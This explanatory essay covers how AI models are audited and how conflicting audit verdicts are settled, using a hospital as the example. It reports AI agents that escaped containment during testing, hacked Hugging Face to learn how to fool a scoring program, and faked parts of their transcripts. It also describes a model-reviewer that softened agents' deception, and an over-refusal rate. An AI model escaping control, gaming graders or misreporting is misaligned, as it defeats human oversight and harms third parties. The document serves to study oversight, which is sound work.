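If one state agency sets the standards, issues the licences, assigns the auditors and reads the only unredacted reports, it has become a gatekeeper. The hospital would depend on the agency's word instead of the developer's or a single auditor's. The agency might grow too close to the industry, or a new governor might fill it with people who oppose the law. It might also do little, like the department in New York City.

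After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects the firms' work and fines them. Firms aren't supposed to know in advance which of their audits it will inspect. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board, obtained secret lists of coming inspections and revised some of its work beforehand. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. The re-checks in Gujarat would have failed in the same way if auditors had known where the engineers were going next.

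Several safeguards make such an agency less of a gatekeeper:

- Different bodies can do different jobs. One could issue licences, another run the lottery and a third carry out the re-checks, so that corrupting one of them isn't enough.
- The agency can publish its reasons for granting or refusing a licence, and each auditor's record in re-checks. An auditor who loses a licence can then appeal to a court, and outsiders can see whether the agency favours anyone.
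- More than one public body can receive the full reports. SB 813 already requires verification organisations to send their annual reports to the legislature as well as the agency, though these describe methods and funding, not a developer's secrets.
- Somebody can audit the agency. New York's comptroller did this to the city department, and without him the public would know of one violation among the 32 companies instead of 17 possible ones.
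- Developers can face audits under several governments' laws. An agency in California would find it harder to overlook a fault if an auditor working under Illinois's law might report it.

Licensing can also create gatekeepers among auditors. Applications, insurance and annual reports cost money, and a large accounting firm can afford them more easily than a group of ten researchers. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants automatically meet some of the requirements. If only two or three firms hold licences, the agency will hesitate to revoke one. Scholl writes that governments have already held back from destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. To make its threats believable, an agency therefore has to keep enough auditors in business, for example by paying smaller groups to do re-checks until they are ready to lead an audit.

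## Using several checkers and settling their disagreements

Even a carefully chosen auditor can miss things. Suppose the hospital uses three auditors, and each would miss a serious flaw in the model 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

Auditors' mistakes are rarely independent, though. For example, three institutes that all rerun the brochure's 500 questions will all fail to notice leaked ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot like this, where all three are certain to miss it. The chance that nobody finds it is then

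0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 ≈ 0.124,

or about 12%, more than four times as high.

Each extra auditor is another party that knows the developer's secrets. If three auditors each have an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

| Auditors | Chance that all miss the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the same blind spot | 12.4% | 5.9% |
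| Ten with the same blind spot | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Two with the same blind spot and one without it | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Adding seven auditors of the same kind to the original three barely lowers the chance of missing the flaw, and it triples the risk of a leak. Replacing one of the three with an auditor who works differently more than halves the chance of missing the flaw and adds no risk of a leak. Differences in method, funding and data therefore matter more than the number of auditors. One auditor might rerun the old questions, another write new ones and a third search the training data. If the same developer pays all three, they have the same reason to be lenient. And if all three read only the files it selected, one missing file can mislead them all. Running the test on chips from several makers protects only against faulty or rigged hardware.

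A supervisor can measure how often two auditors miss the same faults by planting some. Suppose she plants 100 and each auditor misses 30. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about nine of the same faults. If both miss 25 of the same faults, the second auditor has found only five that the first one missed.

It also matters whether the auditors are looking for the same thing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different job for each of the four evaluators that signed with OpenAI in November 2026. Transluce, for example, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Splitting the work lets the evaluators check more things, but it doesn't give OpenAI four chances to catch the same flaw.

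The hospital also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. If each auditor wrongly rejects a sound model 5% of the time, at least one of three will do so 14% of the time. Requiring two of the three to agree before rejecting a model cuts false alarms to 0.7%, but it raises the chance of missing a real flaw from 2.7% to 21.6%, even if the auditors share no blind spot. Checking each other's findings is usually better than voting. An auditor who finds a dangerous answer can show the others how to reproduce it.

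### Three accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models ran as AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. Hundreds of the agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face published its findings on July 29. On August 26, OpenAI published a report, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint one.

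| Investigator | Main records | What it was best placed to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Evidence from its own systems, and logs from an outside service the agents had used | What the intruders did to Hugging Face, and when |
| OpenAI | Its internal systems, the agents' transcripts and its staff | Which models were responsible, and which warnings it had missed |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Why the agents joined in, and how they cooperated |

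Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could explain the attack from its own records alone. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found out almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

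According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. It recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings. Only OpenAI could have revealed how many warnings it missed. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On June 27, staff responding to an alert traced the activity to a hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company.

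The accounts agree on the basic facts. OpenAI's report and the joint report attribute most of the activity to the unreleased model, and METR and Redwood put its share of the agents at about 95%. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts support that date.

They differ on the motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, in the passage that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the joint report, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents thought it would check how they had obtained each answer. (It didn't.)

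The joint report's explanation is more likely to be right, because its investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from actions. But even this evidence depends on how the investigators read it. There was far too much text for three people, so they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have most of it read by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been one of the attackers.

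This created a risk of a shared blind spot. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had misleadingly described something it submitted to Hugging Face, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators had Sol review the case again, it replied that the first summary might have been too harsh. They saw no sign that Sol had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, although OpenAI would have had to let it read the transcripts.

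### Checking whether the records were complete

METR and Redwood originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they used one set of records to check the other:

1. They picked 100 messages at random from the copy of the message board.
2. They searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.
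3. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three.

OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the collection.

The additional records changed the investigators' conclusions. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's view of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If the investigators had stopped after the first two days, they would have published a less accurate report, and nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected it.

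Several things remain unverified:

- **OpenAI's own report.** METR and Redwood did not see it before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it.
- **Events outside the agreed dates.** OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13. The agents had been using message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.
- **The main model's behavior.** The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.
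- **The records themselves.** About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had faked. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, by which time agents had gained enough control to alter it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out.

According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a thorough investigation of such an incident would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The August team had most of the transcripts and some interviews.

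OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings. Jackson and Ford object that the company responsible for the attack chose the investigators and decided what they saw. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, though without OpenAI's cooperation the public would probably still believe that the agents had been after the answers.

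### When competitors test each other

A developer could also let a competitor test its model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models for the tests.

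Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes. Which result is better depends on the scoring rule. A nurse asking about a dose is safer with a refusal than with a wrong number, but a model that refuses 70% of her questions is not very useful to her.

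Competitors know where models tend to fail, and they don't depend on each other for fees. They may still have reasons to exaggerate a rival's faults, or to go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment. They may also share blind spots, because they train similar models and hire from the same small group of researchers. The 2025 exercise didn't cover either company's internal practices, so the hospital couldn't have learned from it whether a developer had skipped its tests.

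### Reports from people no company has chosen

In all these arrangements, the developer decides who gets access. Independent researchers and ordinary users far outnumber professional auditors and can find flaws without being invited. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

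Researchers who find a security hole in ordinary software usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish their findings. Many companies also pay them a reward, called a bug bounty.

People who test AI models are in a weaker position. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a researcher who finds a flaw may lose her account or face a lawsuit. The image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film stills.

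Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025):

1. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form that records the system's version, what happened, how to reproduce it and whom it might harm. They would also follow agreed rules, such as not exposing other people's private data.
2. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and offer a legal safe harbour. This is a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith and follow the rules.
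3. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital notices that the model leaves out warnings about kidney disease. Under this system, she could report it without first persuading an auditor to investigate. If other developers' models had the same fault, the centre would tell those developers too.

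Someone has to decide what counts as good faith, since a person caught trying to get weapons advice could claim to be a researcher. If the developer decides, it can protect friendly researchers and ban critics. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or giving people a fair way to appeal a ban. A developer's promise also can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action.

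Companies offer researchers uneven protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all promised not to take legal action against people who follow their rules when reporting security holes, but they offer less protection for research into a model's outputs. Google's AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered up to $25,000 for certain jailbreaks, but they chose who could take part, and OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty required participants to keep their findings confidential. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research, which protects researchers only from legal action by companies that adopt it.

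The pharmacist's discovery is neither a security hole nor a jailbreak, so she probably wouldn't qualify for a reward under any of these programmes. Open reporting also gives the hospital no assurance when nobody reports a flaw, because people may never have looked for one.

### What to compare when verdicts conflict

With several checkers at work, some of them will disagree. Suppose the institute reports 460 acceptable answers out of 500, and a second auditor, using her own questions, reports 425. The difference of 7 percentage points is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two should compare four things before either accuses the other of dishonesty:

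1. **Model version.** They compare the hashes in their reports. If the developer changed its safety filter between the tests, both scores may be right.
2. **Test set-up.** They compare the system prompt, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test.
3. **Scoring rule.** Each grades the other's saved answers, which doesn't require running the model again.
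4. **Data.** Each runs the other's questions.

They can find the cause by starting with the institute's test and changing one thing at a time. Perhaps the score is 459 with the second auditor's version of the model, 456 when they also use her set-up, 428 when they add her scoring rule and 425 with her questions. Scoring then accounts for 28 of the 35 points. It may turn out that she fails every answer that leaves out a kidney warning and the institute doesn't. (The order of the changes can affect these numbers, so a careful checker would try more than one.)

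If all four things match and the scores still differ by more than chance would explain, the next step is to look for altered transcripts, undisclosed payments or runs that somebody left out of the log.

A case from September 2026 shows how much the set-up alone can affect a model's score. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model plays simple puzzle games without being told the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two best scores for the model on the same hidden set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%, from runs with two different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

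| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but this isn't the main reason for the gap. The harness still makes a 36-point difference at maximum effort, as the table shows.

Both scores are correct. The Standard harness treats every developer's model the same way, so its score is better for comparing models. The other score is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra with software that uses OpenAI's features.

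News outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score and label them clearly.

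The same procedure explains much of the disagreement about the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators studied the same event with different data, and there is no reason to think any of them was dishonest about the motive.

### Who decides, and what a dissent adds

Some disagreements remain after all these comparisons. If the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the developer skipped nine tests, the two auditors can ask a third to examine only that point. They should choose the third auditor before the audit begins, because afterwards each side will prefer someone likely to agree with it.

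A third auditor can't settle a dispute about how much risk is acceptable. That decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it and must answer for the result. The hospital can decide whether to use the model for drug doses, and a regulator can decide whether the developer may sell it. The developer shouldn't have the final word on its own case. When METR disagreed with Anthropic's account of how fast its research was speeding up, readers could at least see both positions.

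Courts can decide whether a company broke the law and order it to produce records. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and pointed to its own report and the independent one. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not separately confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

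A lawsuit may take years, and a ruling that OpenAI misled the public would not establish that its current models are safe. The hospital has to choose sooner. It could write a temporary rule into its contract, for example that nurses may not use the model for doses while auditors disagree about them.

Auditors who disagree should publish their reasons, whoever makes the final decision. On the commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis, six of the ten members endorsed the main report, and the other four wrote two dissents, which argued mainly about what had caused the crisis. Readers could see which conclusions were in dispute, which they couldn't have done if the ten had negotiated a vague text they could all sign.

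A dissent also makes it harder for a developer to quote only the favourable verdict. The developer may reply that experts always disagree, which is easier to do if the dissenter expresses only unease. A dissent is most useful when the dissenter identifies the disputed evidence and explains what would change their mind. If two auditors approve the model and a third writes that it failed 40 of 60 dose questions, the hospital can have its own pharmacist read those 40 answers.
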